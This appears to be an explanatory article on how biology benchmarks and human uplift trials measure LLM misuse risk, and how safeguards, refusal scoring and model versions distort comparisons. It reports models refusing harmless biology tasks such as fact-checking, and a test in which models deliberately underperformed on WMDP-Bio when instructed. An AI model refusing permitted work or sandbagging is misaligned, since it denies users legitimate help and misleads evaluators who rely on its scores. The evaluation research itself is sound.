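# Differences in model variant, safeguards and tools between biology benchmarks and human trials

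## What is tested in a biology benchmark and in a human trial

AI language models now outscore human experts on many written biology tests. But some trials have found that giving people such models helps them very little in carrying out biological work.

Developers and researchers use biology benchmarks and human trials to judge whether a large language model (LLM), the type of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, could help someone misuse biology, for instance to make a weapon. They can't test this directly, so they use substitute tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model completes alone, and an evaluator scores its answers against a key. A human uplift trial compares how well people do a task with and without a model, and both groups usually have internet access.

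*LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models on eight benchmarks, ten times each. OpenAI's o3 did twice as well as expert virologists on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which covers laboratory problems. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 77 beginners used models of the same generation, including o3, in a working laboratory. Only 5.2% of them finished the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of the 76 beginners who had only the internet. Other trials have found that models help novices. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate on written and computer-based tasks as novices without them.

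The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cautions against comparing uplift estimates directly, because the studies range from written benchmarks to controlled laboratory work. The tasks differ, since answering a written question about cells requires no manual skill. The systems tested often differ too, which is harder to notice because one product name can cover several versions of a model with different safeguards and tools.

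### How a benchmark works

SecureBio designs each of its biology benchmarks to measure a single capability, then combines them into a suite that covers the capabilities one route to an attack would require. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes a VCT question in which the model reads about an experiment that needs troubleshooting and decides which factors to change.

ProtocolQA, part of a general biology benchmark named LAB-Bench, has the same format and a harmless subject. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) explains that its questions were made by altering or removing individual steps in published protocols (the written instructions for an experiment). The model has to work out which step needs correcting. All 82 questions are multiple choice. In an invented example, a procedure for growing baker's yeast omits the sugar, the question reports that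 the yeast barely grew, and the model scores a point for choosing the one answer of four that puts the sugar back.

Whether a model is "better than experts" on a benchmark depends a good deal on the questions and on which expert's score is the threshold. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves and set three questions on each. They avoided procedures available online so that a model could not have memorised the answers. Twelve other experts then took the test, and OpenAI used the 80th percentile of their scores, 36.4%, as its threshold. Every model it tested, including o3, scored below that. Results also depend on difficulty. On *LABBench2* (2026), a harder successor to LAB-Bench, models' accuracy fell by 26% to 46%, depending on the type of task.

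In a benchmark run, software sends each question to the model, collects the answer and marks it, with no person involved. Zhang and colleagues, for example, tested models on their multiple-choice sets with "zero-shot" prompting, which means that the prompt contains no worked examples. Each question listed between four and ten statements, and the model had to identify all the true ones.

### How an uplift trial works

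In an uplift trial, the organisers recruit participants, give some of them access to a model and withhold it from the rest, who form the control group. Conditions should otherwise be the same for both groups. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, both groups had the same equipment and the same access to ordinary websites, but firewalls blocked the control group's access to language models, including the AI summaries in search engines. An independent statistician assigned people to groups at random. The staff who measured the results did not know which group a sample came from, and the team had registered its main outcome in advance.

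A trial can randomly assign participants to separate groups, as Zhang and colleagues did with 47 people who had a technical background. They had ten others alternate between working with and without models, so that each person served as their own comparison.

The usual measure of the result is a ratio. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, define it as

*U* = *HAI* / *H*

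where *HAI* is the performance of people with the model and *H* the performance of people without it. A value of 1 means that the model made no difference, and a value of 5 means that people did five times as well with it. If people alone score zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that case as a warning that the model has made something newly possible. For the core tasks in the laboratory trial *U* comes to 0.79, a figure that rests on four successes in one group and five in the other and so says little by itself.

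Vaccaro and colleagues also want every trial to include a third condition in which the model does the same tasks alone, which is in effect a benchmark run on the trial's own material. The model's score in this condition, *AI*, makes it possible to calculate a second ratio, *S* = *HAI* / max(*H*, *AI*). When *S* is below 1, people working with the model did worse than either the people alone or the model alone, whichever scored higher.

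Some papers use the word "uplift" for results from studies with no human participants. *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (2026) uses it to mean a change in a benchmark score when access to the model changes, and disclaims any conclusion about human capability.

### The layers of a test configuration

In both kinds of test, "the model" is shorthand for a stack of parts. The test configuration is the whole stack: model version, refusal training, filters, tools, prompting and interface. Different people control different parts of it, and control shifts between a benchmark run and a trial. The usual arrangement looks like this:

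| Layer | Who controls it in a benchmark run | Who controls it in an uplift trial |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and snapshot | The developer makes them; the evaluator chooses among those on offer | The developer makes them; the organisers choose, and new releases may arrive mid-trial |
| Refusal training | The developer, which may supply a version without it | The developer; participants get the public version unless it supplies another |
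| Safety classifiers | The developer, which can switch them off for a test | The developer; they stay on unless the organisers obtain an exemption |
| System prompt | The evaluator | The developer in a public chat product; the organisers in a custom one |
| Tools | The evaluator | The organisers decide what is available, and participants decide what to use |
| Interface | The evaluator's software, with no human user | The developer or the organisers |
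| Prompting | The evaluator, with one method for all questions | Each participant |

Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy, or snapshot, is the model as it stood at one date or version. Evaluators often test several snapshots before release, and the one used in a human trial may not be the one the developer releases. In a long trial, the tested models can instead become outdated as developers release new ones. Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through Zhang and colleagues' data collection, and they added it to the models on offer; 11% of participants used it.

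Refusal training also changes the weights, so the model itself declines certain requests, but it never separates harmful requests from harmless ones perfectly. Reflection reports in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) that its model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Beam therefore does not comply with nearly one harmless request in five, and a benchmark question about viruses could easily be among them. Beam is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. The user then controls most of what the right-hand column of the table lists, and no filter on the developer's servers applies.

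A safety classifier is a separate program that reads requests or answers and blocks some of them. Because it is not part of the model's weights, the developer can change it at any time without changing the model. In August 2026, Anthropic changed its safeguards to cut biology blocks on its model Claude Fable 5 by about 85%, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). It continued to block work in virology and toxicology. Trials of "Claude Fable 5" before and after that change would have tested different systems.

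Refusals and filters also operate in sequence. In *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, the later checks run only if the provider returns a helpful draft instead of refusing. If a log records only that the user got no answer, a reader cannot tell which layer was responsible or whether the next one would have blocked the answer anyway. This is one reason the paper calls the refusal rate too coarse a measure.

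The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message, and it can include safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the safety instructions in the system prompt of the company's public chat site improved the model's handling of harmful requests. An evaluator who sends questions directly to the model will usually leave those instructions out.

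Tools let a model search the web, run code or consult databases, and a scaffold is the software around the model that lets it use them and work through many steps. The evaluator decides whether the model has tools in a benchmark run, but participants in a trial may never use the tools available to them. They may also leave features of the model itself unused. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the people with model access never uploaded an image for it to examine.

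The interface can slow people down in a human trial, though it hardly matters in a benchmark. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a biology exercise in which teams of users ran into serious operational problems. Anthropic traced these problems to particular product surfaces and to tool use, not necessarily to the model's ability.

Biology benchmarks and human trials differ most in prompting. Evaluators use prompting, repeated sampling and tools to get a model's best performance, while a novice types whatever comes to mind. Hong and colleagues gave all their participants four hours of training in using language models, and still suspected that they had failed to draw out what the models could do. Small changes to an evaluator's setup can also shift scores. When Anthropic updated its VCT software to support newer settings for how long a model thinks,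 Claude Opus 5 went from 0.59 to 0.55 and Claude Mythos 5 from 0.56 to 0.59, which reversed their order. Anthropic does not regard these shifts as meaningful, and a gap of a few hundredths between two configurations deserves the same caution.

### Three safeguard conditions under one model name

Reports often describe a model as tested "without safeguards", which can refer to two quite different systems. People easily confuse both with the system the public uses.

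A helpful-only model is a version the developer has trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful requests. Its weights differ from the public model's, and it may come from an earlier snapshot. Evaluators use it to test what a model can answer when it does not refuse.

A production model with its safety classifiers switched off has no external filter on the conversation, but it has the same weights as the public version, so it keeps its refusal training and can still decline to answer. Hong and colleagues state that their models had no safety classifiers enabled. They do not mention helpful-only versions, so the refusal training was presumably still in place.

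The full production system, which ordinary customers use, includes the refusal training, the classifiers and any system prompt the developer adds. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study from Los Alamos National Laboratory, used a public product of this kind. It compared people who had ChatGPT o1 and the internet with people who had only the internet.

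Safeguards can vary widely even when the weights are the same, as in two of Anthropic's current models. In November 2026, the company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, and everyone can use it. Mythos has more permissive safeguards in those fields, and organisations that do beneficial work in biomedicine or cybersecurity can apply to use it. If a virologist with access to Mythos and a student using Fable asked the same question, the model might answer only the virologist.

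Fable 5.2 is thus a full production system. Mythos 5.2 is closer to a production model with its classifiers off, though "more permissive" could still mean some filtering. Neither is a helpful-only model, a third variant that Anthropic keeps for testing. With the previous pair, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that refusals lowered results in its expert testing, its uplift trials and some of its automated biology tests. It therefore took several of the scores from an earlier helpful-only snapshot and ran other biology tests on the final Mythos 5.1, so the same document reports results from two sets of weights under one name.

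The helpful-only version can differ from the public model in more than how often it refuses. Anthropic's helpful-only snapshot still refused or underperformed on a small share of the sensitive biology tasks. Testers also found overconfident plans and guessed figures, and Anthropic suspects that such faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the model it released. Using this version in a trial removes most of the refusals, but it may also give participants somewhat worse advice.

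## How a difference in the tested system distorts the comparison

Suppose a developer reports that a model answers 60% of the questions on a virology benchmark correctly, and a trial then finds that novices with the model do no better than novices with a search engine. If the developer ran the benchmark on a helpful-only version and the novices used the public product, they may not have had a system that could score 60%, so the trial doesn't show that novices can't make use of such a system.

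Some notation helps to separate these two explanations. Write *S*(*c*) for the score a model gets on a benchmark under test configuration *c*, and call the benchmark's configuration *b* and the trial's configuration *t*. A report that puts a benchmark score next to a trial result compares *S*(*b*) with something that people achieved under *t*. That comparison covers two steps:

*S*(*b*) → *S*(*t*) → trial result

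The difference between *S*(*b*) and *S*(*t*) is the configuration effect, because only the system changes while the questions and marking stay the same. The difference between *S*(*t*) and the trial result is the transfer gap. It would remain even if both tests had used the same system, because a novice may ask the wrong thing, fail to notice a wrong answer, or understand a right one and then contaminate the cells. A reader who knows only *S*(*b*) and the trial result can't tell how much of the difference between them comes from the configuration effect and how much from the transfer gap.

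### Scores and uplift are in different units

Evaluators can calculate the configuration effect by subtraction because *S*(*b*) and *S*(*t*) are scores on the same test. The transfer gap is harder to measure because no benchmark score corresponds to a particular uplift ratio *U*. A *U* of 2 could mean that novices went from 5% to 10%, or from 40% to 80%. When participants answer benchmark questions, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' study, their raw scores are on the same scale as the models' scores, but *U* still depends on the control group's score.

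The second step is therefore a prediction of how much a model with a given score should help people, which the trial then tests. Hong and colleagues report a survey in which subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record in forecasting) predicted the outcome of their laboratory trial. They predicted that 27% of the novices with models would finish the core tasks, against 12% of those without (the internet group), a ratio of 2.25. The actual ratio was 0.79. The forecasters also expected nearly twice as many successes in the internet group as there were, so part of their error was in misjudging the difficulty of the laboratory work rather than the models.

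Vaccaro and colleagues propose to make such predictions more systematic with a regression of the form

*U* ~ *β*₁*BM*₁ + *β*₂*BM*₂ + … + *β*ₙ*BM*ₙ

where each *BM* is a model's score on one benchmark and each *β* is a weight that researchers estimate from past trials. They could then estimate a new model's uplift from its scores and keep human trials for spot checks. So far there is little data for estimating the weights: of the nine public studies of harmful tasks that Vaccaro and colleagues list, only five have a published uplift ratio. Differences in configuration cause a further problem. If the scores come from helpful-only models and the uplift ratios from filtered products, the weights will absorb the average configuration effect of the past trials. When a developer loosens its filters, the regression will predict too little uplift, even though neither the model's knowledge nor its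 users have changed.

Very high scores make prediction even harder. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* notes that public biology benchmarks saturate rapidly (models soon score near the maximum) and that the implications for real risk are uncertain. Saturation can also hide the effect of a change in configuration. If a model scores 95% both with and without tools, *S*(*b*) and *S*(*t*) are equal, but the tools might still make a large difference to the harder work in a trial.

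### How refusals change a score

Refusals are the easiest part of the configuration effect to work through in numbers. In an invented example, a benchmark has 100 questions and a helpful-only model gets 60 of them right. The production model gives the same answers whenever it answers, but it refuses 25 of the questions. Its score depends on which 25 they are and on how the evaluator treats a refusal:

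| Which 25 questions the production model refuses | Score if refusals count as wrong | Score if the evaluator leaves refusals out |
|---|---|---|
| A typical mix: 15 it would get right, 10 it would get wrong | 45 of 100 (45%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Only questions it would get right | 35 of 100 (35%) | 35 of 75 (47%) |
| Only questions it would get wrong | 60 of 100 (60%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |

When refusals count as wrong, the production score is

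*S*(*t*) = *S*(*b*) − *rq*

where *r* is the refusal rate and *q* is the share of the refused questions that the helpful-only model gets right. If refusals have nothing to do with whether the model knows the answer, *q* is 0.6, the same as the overall score, and *S*(*t*) is 0.60 − 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45. If *q* is 1, *S*(*t*) falls to 0.35, and if *q* is 0 it stays at 0.60. A reader who knows only the helpful-only score and the refusal rate can therefore say no more than that the configuration effect lies between 0 and 25 percentage points. A refusal rate of 25% is not extreme, since LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports rates from 7% to 74% on routine biology tasks.

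Evaluators score refusals differently. Zhang and colleagues scored them as zero when they tested models alone on a long virology task. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), the paper on LatchBio's benchmark, excludes refused runs from its pass rate. With a typical mix of refusals, excluding them gives the production model 60%, the same as the helpful-only model, so the results no longer show the configuration effect. In the bottom row of the table, excluding refusals gives the production model 80%, although it answered no extra questions correctly.

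Refusals cluster by subject. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested models on practical biology tasks that involve writing code. Three of the models refused every attempt at a task related to screening DNA orders, but only one refused any attempt at programming a laboratory robot. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that overcautious models refused harmless questions close to dangerous subjects rather than harmless questions in general. Models can refuse even clerical work if the subject is sensitive. Turner's *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026) reports refusals from nearly all the models Turner asked to fact-check a review of biosecurity research.

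Current models can easily check a citation, so refusals like Turner's probably replace answers that would have been right, which would put *q* near 1. On a difficult benchmark, the most sensitive questions could also be the hardest, and *q* would then be lower. Evaluators can determine *q* only by running both versions on the same questions.

A refusal may also affect a trial participant more or less than it affects a benchmark score. On a benchmark, the model loses the point. A trial participant can look the answer up elsewhere, and 89.6% of Zhang and colleagues' participants with models gave no sign that safeguards had caused them difficulty. But in laboratory work, where each stage depends on the one before, one unanswered question early on could hold up every later stage. A 15-point drop on the benchmark is therefore only a rough guide to how the same refusals would affect a trial.

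### The bias can run in either direction

Refusals, older snapshots and missing tools all give trial participants a weaker system than the benchmark measured. The Los Alamos pilot, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, used ChatGPT o1, but OpenAI had released o3 and GPT-5 by the time the paper appeared in December 2025. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a trial with 100 participants, used GPT-4 without web browsing or data analysis for security reasons, and OpenAI acknowledged that such tools could have made the model appreciably more useful. When *S*(*t*) is below *S*(*b*), the comparison makes people look worse at using models than they are.

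Trial participants can also have a stronger system than the benchmark measured. Many benchmarks give a model one attempt at each question. Zhang and colleagues' participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest tasks, ask follow-up questions and check one company's model against another's. Zhang and colleagues warn that single-attempt tests could therefore underestimate what people can do with models, but acknowledge that they could also overestimate it. New releases during a trial can also strengthen the system. In Hong and colleagues' trial, which had 39 sessions, participants gained access to GPT-5 on day 28 and Claude Opus 4.1 on day 35. If *S*(*t*) is above *S*(*b*), a poor trial result is more striking than it looks, because people did not benefit even with a better system than the benchmark measured.

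*S*(*t*) is also hard to define when a trial offers several models. If two models each get 60% of a benchmark right and their errors are independent, at least one of them is right on 84% of the questions (1 − 0.4 × 0.4). An expert who could always tell which answer to trust would score 84%, while a novice who picked between them at random would score 60%. The evaluator has to decide which figure describes the trial's configuration. Using 84% counts the novice's inability to recognise a good answer as part of the transfer gap, while using 60% leaves it out.

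Differences in opposite directions can also cancel out, so similar total scores do not mean that the systems were alike. If refusals lower the trial system's score by 15 points and a second model raises it by 15, *S*(*t*) equals *S*(*b*), but the two systems may answer quite different questions correctly.

### Why the causes can't simply be added up

When several parts of the configuration differ, it is natural to ask how much of the effect each part explains. This often has no single answer, because the parts interact. Tools, for instance, matter less to a model that refuses, since a model that declines a question gains nothing from being able to search the web. Continuing the invented example, suppose that tools raise the helpful-only model's score from 60% to 80%, and that the production model refuses a random quarter of the questions in either case:

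| | Helpful-only model | Production model |
|---|---|---|
| With tools | 80% | 60% |
| Without tools | 60% | 45% |

If the benchmark used the helpful-only model with tools and the trial used the production model without them, the configuration effect is 35 points (80 to 45). If an analyst removes the tools first, the tools account for 20 points (80 to 60) and refusals for 15 (60 to 45). If the analyst adds refusals first, refusals account for 20 points and the tools for 15. Both calculations are correct, but the difference taken first looks larger, so a report that gives only one order can make either refusals or tools look like the main cause.

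The interaction can be much stronger than this. At a refusal rate of 75%, the same tools would raise the production score by only 5 points, from 15% to 20%. Tools can also raise the refusal rate itself, if they lead a model into more sensitive tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore want organisers to specify tools, computing time and users' training in advance, and to vary them where possible.

### The same fault in comparisons between trials

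Two trials can both report *U*, so their results can share a unit, but the trials may still have tested different configurations. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, write that studies of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) misuse are hard to compare because they differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what the control group may use, and how they score plans and reach decisions. The tested system belongs on that list too. *BioTIER* (2026) found a gap of 90 percentage points between the best and worst models at refusing risky biology prompts, so two trials with identical participants and tasks could reach different results just because they used different companies' products.

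OpenAI's 2024 trial randomly split 50 biology experts, and separately 50 students, into a group with GPT-4 and a group with only the internet. Only the experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse questions. On a 10-point scale, access to the model raised accuracy by 0.88 points among the experts and 0.25 among the students, and neither increase was statistically significant. Each figure is a fair comparison with that group's own controls. But the difference between them does not show that experts get more out of a model, because the experts also had a model that would answer more questions. OpenAI names the research version as one possible reason why its conclusions differed from those of an earlier study by the research organisation RAND, along with differences in sample size, scoring and task design.

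A model can also change during a trial without the organisers' knowledge. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had run or were running uplift studies. One of them had started to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and no longer had access to the earlier snapshot. SecureBio also saw large changes in models' results over the three months of its evaluation.

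Paskov and colleagues point out that if an update during a trial reaches all participants with model access at the same time, the comparison with the control group can remain valid, but the result describes a changing system. If the update reaches only some of them, people in the same group have received different treatments, and the organisers may mistake the effect of the update for a difference between participants. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) therefore recommends treating a single study as "informative about a specific configuration", not as evidence about AI in general.

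### Upper bounds and realistic estimates

Developers can reasonably reply to much of this that the mismatch is deliberate. Evaluators use a benchmark to find out the most a model could do for anyone, including someone who obtains it without its safeguards, while organisers of a trial want to know what people manage in practice. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) separates these questions by committing the company to measure "the full extent of model capabilities" before release, and then to judge how likely severe harm would be with the safeguards in place. On this view, *S*(*b*) ought to be higher than *S*(*t*), and a gap between the benchmark and the trial is to be expected.

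This defence holds as long as each result is used only to answer the question its own test was meant to address. Some conclusions also carry over from one test to the other. If configuration *b* is at least as strong as *t*, a low benchmark score implies that the public product would also score low. If people gain a great deal from a filtered product, they would probably gain at least as much from the same model without filters.

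The defence fails when someone uses one result to refute the other. Suppose again that a helpful-only model scores 60% and that a trial of the production model finds no uplift. The trial doesn't show that the benchmark exaggerated the danger, because novices may have done badly only because the production model refused to share what it knew. They may also be unable to use the model's knowledge in any version. If refusals made the difference, the danger could return when the developer loosens its safeguards, as Anthropic did with Claude Fable 5 in August 2026. It is also a mistake to dismiss the trial because the helpful-only score is high, since the trial may accurately reflect the uplift from the product that people can use.

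*S*(*b*) may not even be an upper bound. OpenAI's framework describes any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", and AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the purpose of such tests is to set an upper limit. A model may give a wrong answer only because the evaluator did not find the right prompt or tool. Participants with several models, web access and many hours could therefore outperform a helpful-only model that answers each question once, without tools, even if it never refuses.

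Some trials also do not give a realistic estimate of a public product. Gupta and colleagues tested a pre-release Amazon model, and they state that their findings informed decisions about safeguards "rather than characterizing deployed model behavior". Hong and colleagues ran their trial without safety classifiers, on models chosen for their scores in Justen's benchmark study. They describe their result as a gap between benchmark performance and real-world usefulness. That interpretation is sound if the models in the laboratory would have scored about as well as Justen's did, which is more likely with the classifiers off. They also caution that their result may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", or of what novices could do with additional tools and scaffolding.

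## Biology benchmarks with and without refusals

How much a model's configuration matters depends partly on how evaluators run a benchmark, especially on what they do when the model refuses to answer. Most of the published evidence comes from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA), and WMDP-Bio (a test of hazardous knowledge).

### How evaluators run the main question sets

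VCT has 322 questions about practical virology, some with an image. It excludes general laboratory methods and overtly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Guessing true or false at random for each statement has a 1 in 16 chance of earning credit on a question with four statements, and about a 1 in 1,000 chance on a question with ten.

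The 36 virologists who took the test averaged 22.1%, and developers have set different thresholds based on their scores. Anthropic treats a model's score as notable if it reaches the virologists' average. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the threshold is 31%, an estimate of the 80th percentile of the virologists' scores.

SecureBio, the nonprofit that helped create VCT, runs the test at least ten times on each model and averages the results. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. That margin can only reflect variation between runs. If the 322 questions are a sample of all the virology questions one might ask, the choice of questions adds a standard error of nearly 3 points.

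LAB-Bench covers ordinary research tasks, and evaluators have used it in more than one format. For Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), evaluators kept the multiple-choice format but shuffled the answer choices and asked each question several times, so that a model couldn't gain by favoring the first option. OpenAI rewrote 108 of its ProtocolQA questions as short-answer questions, which are harder, and gave them to 19 scientists with doctorates, whose 80th percentile score was 54%. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, well below OpenAI's expert threshold, although it scored well above the expert threshold on VCT.

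WMDP-Bio is the multiple-choice biology section of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) benchmark. OpenAI used 400 WMDP questions, with three attempts at each, to test whether its models could deliberately underperform. Instructing them to do so lowered accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%, with no change to the questions or model weights. Developers now check for deliberate underperformance, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on it in its assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

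None of these question sets needs tools. Evaluators supply tools mainly for agentic tests, in which a model carries out a task over many steps.

Justen's 2025 evaluation is the clearest case of benchmarks run on models that the public could use. The models were released between November 2022 and April 2025, so their refusal training was presumably in place. Asking a model to reason step by step before answering did little better than simply asking the question. The scores therefore show roughly what an ordinary user with well-formatted questions would have got, which makes them easier to compare with a trial of public products than scores from helpful-only models would be.

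### What happens to a refused question

OpenAI used a model with refusal training to test whether GPT-6 Astra could help novices. It identified refusals with automated probes and reports every score twice. The original score gives no special credit for refusals. The adjusted score counts all refusals and "safe completions" (deliberately limited replies) as correct answers.

| Test | Expert threshold | Original score | Adjusted score | Difference (points) |
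|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% | 4.0 |
| VCT | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% | 7.3 |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% | 15.0 |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% | 26.7 |

The adjusted score is an upper bound, because it counts every question the model declined as correct. On the last test, a set of 60 unpublished multiple-choice questions, whether Astra exceeds the expert threshold depends on how refusals are scored. Its score is 17 points below the threshold without the adjustment and 10 points above it with the adjustment.

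Adjusted scores can also mislead, because they can rise when a model refuses more often, even if its ability in biology has not improved. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's reported scores to safety training rather than greater ability.

SecureBio also tested Astra before its release and reported a score of 57.8% on VCT, excluding refused questions. Excluding them from OpenAI's own run would give about 60% (55.8% divided by the 92.7% of questions that remain). The same set of answers could therefore score 56%, 60% or 63%, depending only on the scoring rule.

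How an evaluator scores refusals matters far more when a model refuses most of a test. Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, a set of questions about especially dangerous pathogens, but still outscored GPT-5.5 when SecureBio excluded refusals. For example, a model that answers a tenth of the questions and gets 70% of those right scores 70% if the evaluator excludes refusals, 7% if they count as wrong and 97% if they count as right. The 70% score is hard to interpret because the questions a model answers may be easier than the ones it refuses.

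All these methods require someone to decide what counts as a refusal. SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes wrote that it could not help and then did part of the task. On one planning task, it included a refusal in every run and still scored above zero. SecureBio excludes such runs from its refusal-corrected scores, even when the rest of the answer earned marks. Users may therefore get some help from refused requests even when the refusal rate is high.

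### Which version each developer tests

Most leading developers publish safety evaluations with their new models (*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, 2025). These documents are the main public record of which model version was given which test, and they are sometimes hard to follow.

Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 contradicts itself about which version of the model was tested. According to the description of methods, several scores came from an earlier helpful-only snapshot, including some from the automated tests on known biological weapons. According to the summary of findings, every evaluation was run on the final Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.58 on VCT, one of the automated tests on known weapons, but the card does not make clear which version produced that score. The two accounts agree only about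 the automated tests on novel weapons, which involve predicting and designing biological sequences. Anthropic ran those on the final version.

OpenAI divides its tests by danger level. For the "High" level, which concerns help to novices, it used the version with refusal training and adjusted the scores as described above. For the "Critical" level, which concerns help to experts with new threats, it also used a helpful-only version, because it has trained its models to refuse much of that work. It tried various prompts and scaffolds where relevant.

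The Critical tests give a rare direct comparison of the two versions on the same tasks:

| Prediction task | Astra with refusal training | Helpful-only Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Effects of mutations on a human protein (higher is better) | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Virus entry into cells (higher is better) | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Evolution of a virus that infects bacteria (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 |

The helpful-only version did slightly better on two tasks and slightly worse on the protein task. If the versions differed only in how often they refused, the helpful-only one should do worse only by chance. Its lower protein score may be due to chance, or the training that produced this version may have changed other things too. In either case, refusals alone don't explain the differences between the helpful-only and production scores.

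OpenAI has since added different kinds of tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model estimates how likely an experiment is to support a hypothesis, using 21 results that the researchers had not yet published. Another simulates laboratory work on harmless organisms. Models should refuse less often on harmless subjects, so versions with and without refusals should score more alike, but their scores would be weaker evidence of how the public model handles dangerous requests.

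Google DeepMind ran its full set of evaluations for Gemini 3 Pro on "a similar earlier version" and based its safety decision on those results. It then did limited testing on the final version and found no sign that it needed to repeat the full set. Its published multiple-choice scores, including those for LAB-Bench and VCT, are for the final version. In its account of these tests, Google DeepMind does not explain how it scored refusals, so readers can't tell whether a low score reflects a lack of knowledge or refusals to answer.

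Epoch AI found that the methods and results of biorisk evaluations are often very opaque. Developers may be withholding details to avoid spreading dangerous information, but Epoch AI doubts that this fully explains the opacity.

### SecureBio's tests of unreleased models

Outside evaluators sometimes get a configuration that the public never gets. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two pre-release snapshots of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filter switched off but the refusal training still in place.

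The later of the two snapshots refused no questions on VCT and 0.1% on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test. It refused 4.9% of World Class Bio, a set of 96 free-response questions on very rare expert knowledge. It refused more often on agentic tasks. It wholly or partly refused 23% of attempts at a DNA screening task, and it refused often on most steps of a protein design exercise.

Conversation also produced more refusals than VCT did. Three biologists from SecureBio spent about 22 hours questioning the two snapshots by hand. Two of them had trouble finding the limits of the models' knowledge in their own areas of virology because the models refused so often. Participants in human trials also hold conversations, rather than submitting lists of statements to mark as true or false, so a model that refuses nothing on a virology benchmark may still refuse many of their virology questions.

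On SecureBio's refusal benchmark, BioTIER, the GPT-5.5 snapshot, which did not have safety classifiers on, refused fewer harmful prompts than GPT-5.4, which did. SecureBio therefore drew no conclusion about how well GPT-5.5 would refuse such prompts once it was in public use.

SecureBio had access to a pre-release snapshot of GPT-6 Astra, a helpful-only snapshot and two configurations with safeguards. It took its VCT score from the ordinary pre-release snapshot rather than the helpful-only one, and ran the capability tests with OpenAI's production classifiers off. So an outside evaluator's score can come from a version that is neither fully unrestricted nor the one customers use.

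### Separating a provider's refusals from later filters

*Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, a July 2026 study by Dipesh Tharu Mahato of New York University, sets out a way to tell a provider's refusals from the work of a filter that someone else has added afterwards. For each request, *P* is 1 if the provider refuses and 0 if it answers. *D* is 1 if the added filter then attaches a warning, edits the answer or blocks it, and 0 if it lets the answer through. *I* is 1 if the user meets any of these interventions:

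*I* = *P* + (1 − *P*)*D*

If the provider refuses, (1 − *P*) is zero, so *D* drops out and the user gets a refusal regardless of the filter. If the provider answers, *I* equals *D*, so the filter alone determines whether there is an intervention. The same reasoning applies to rates. If a provider refuses 33% of requests and the filter intervenes on 10% of the remainder, users encounter a refusal or a filter intervention on about 40% of requests (0.33 + 0.67 × 0.10).

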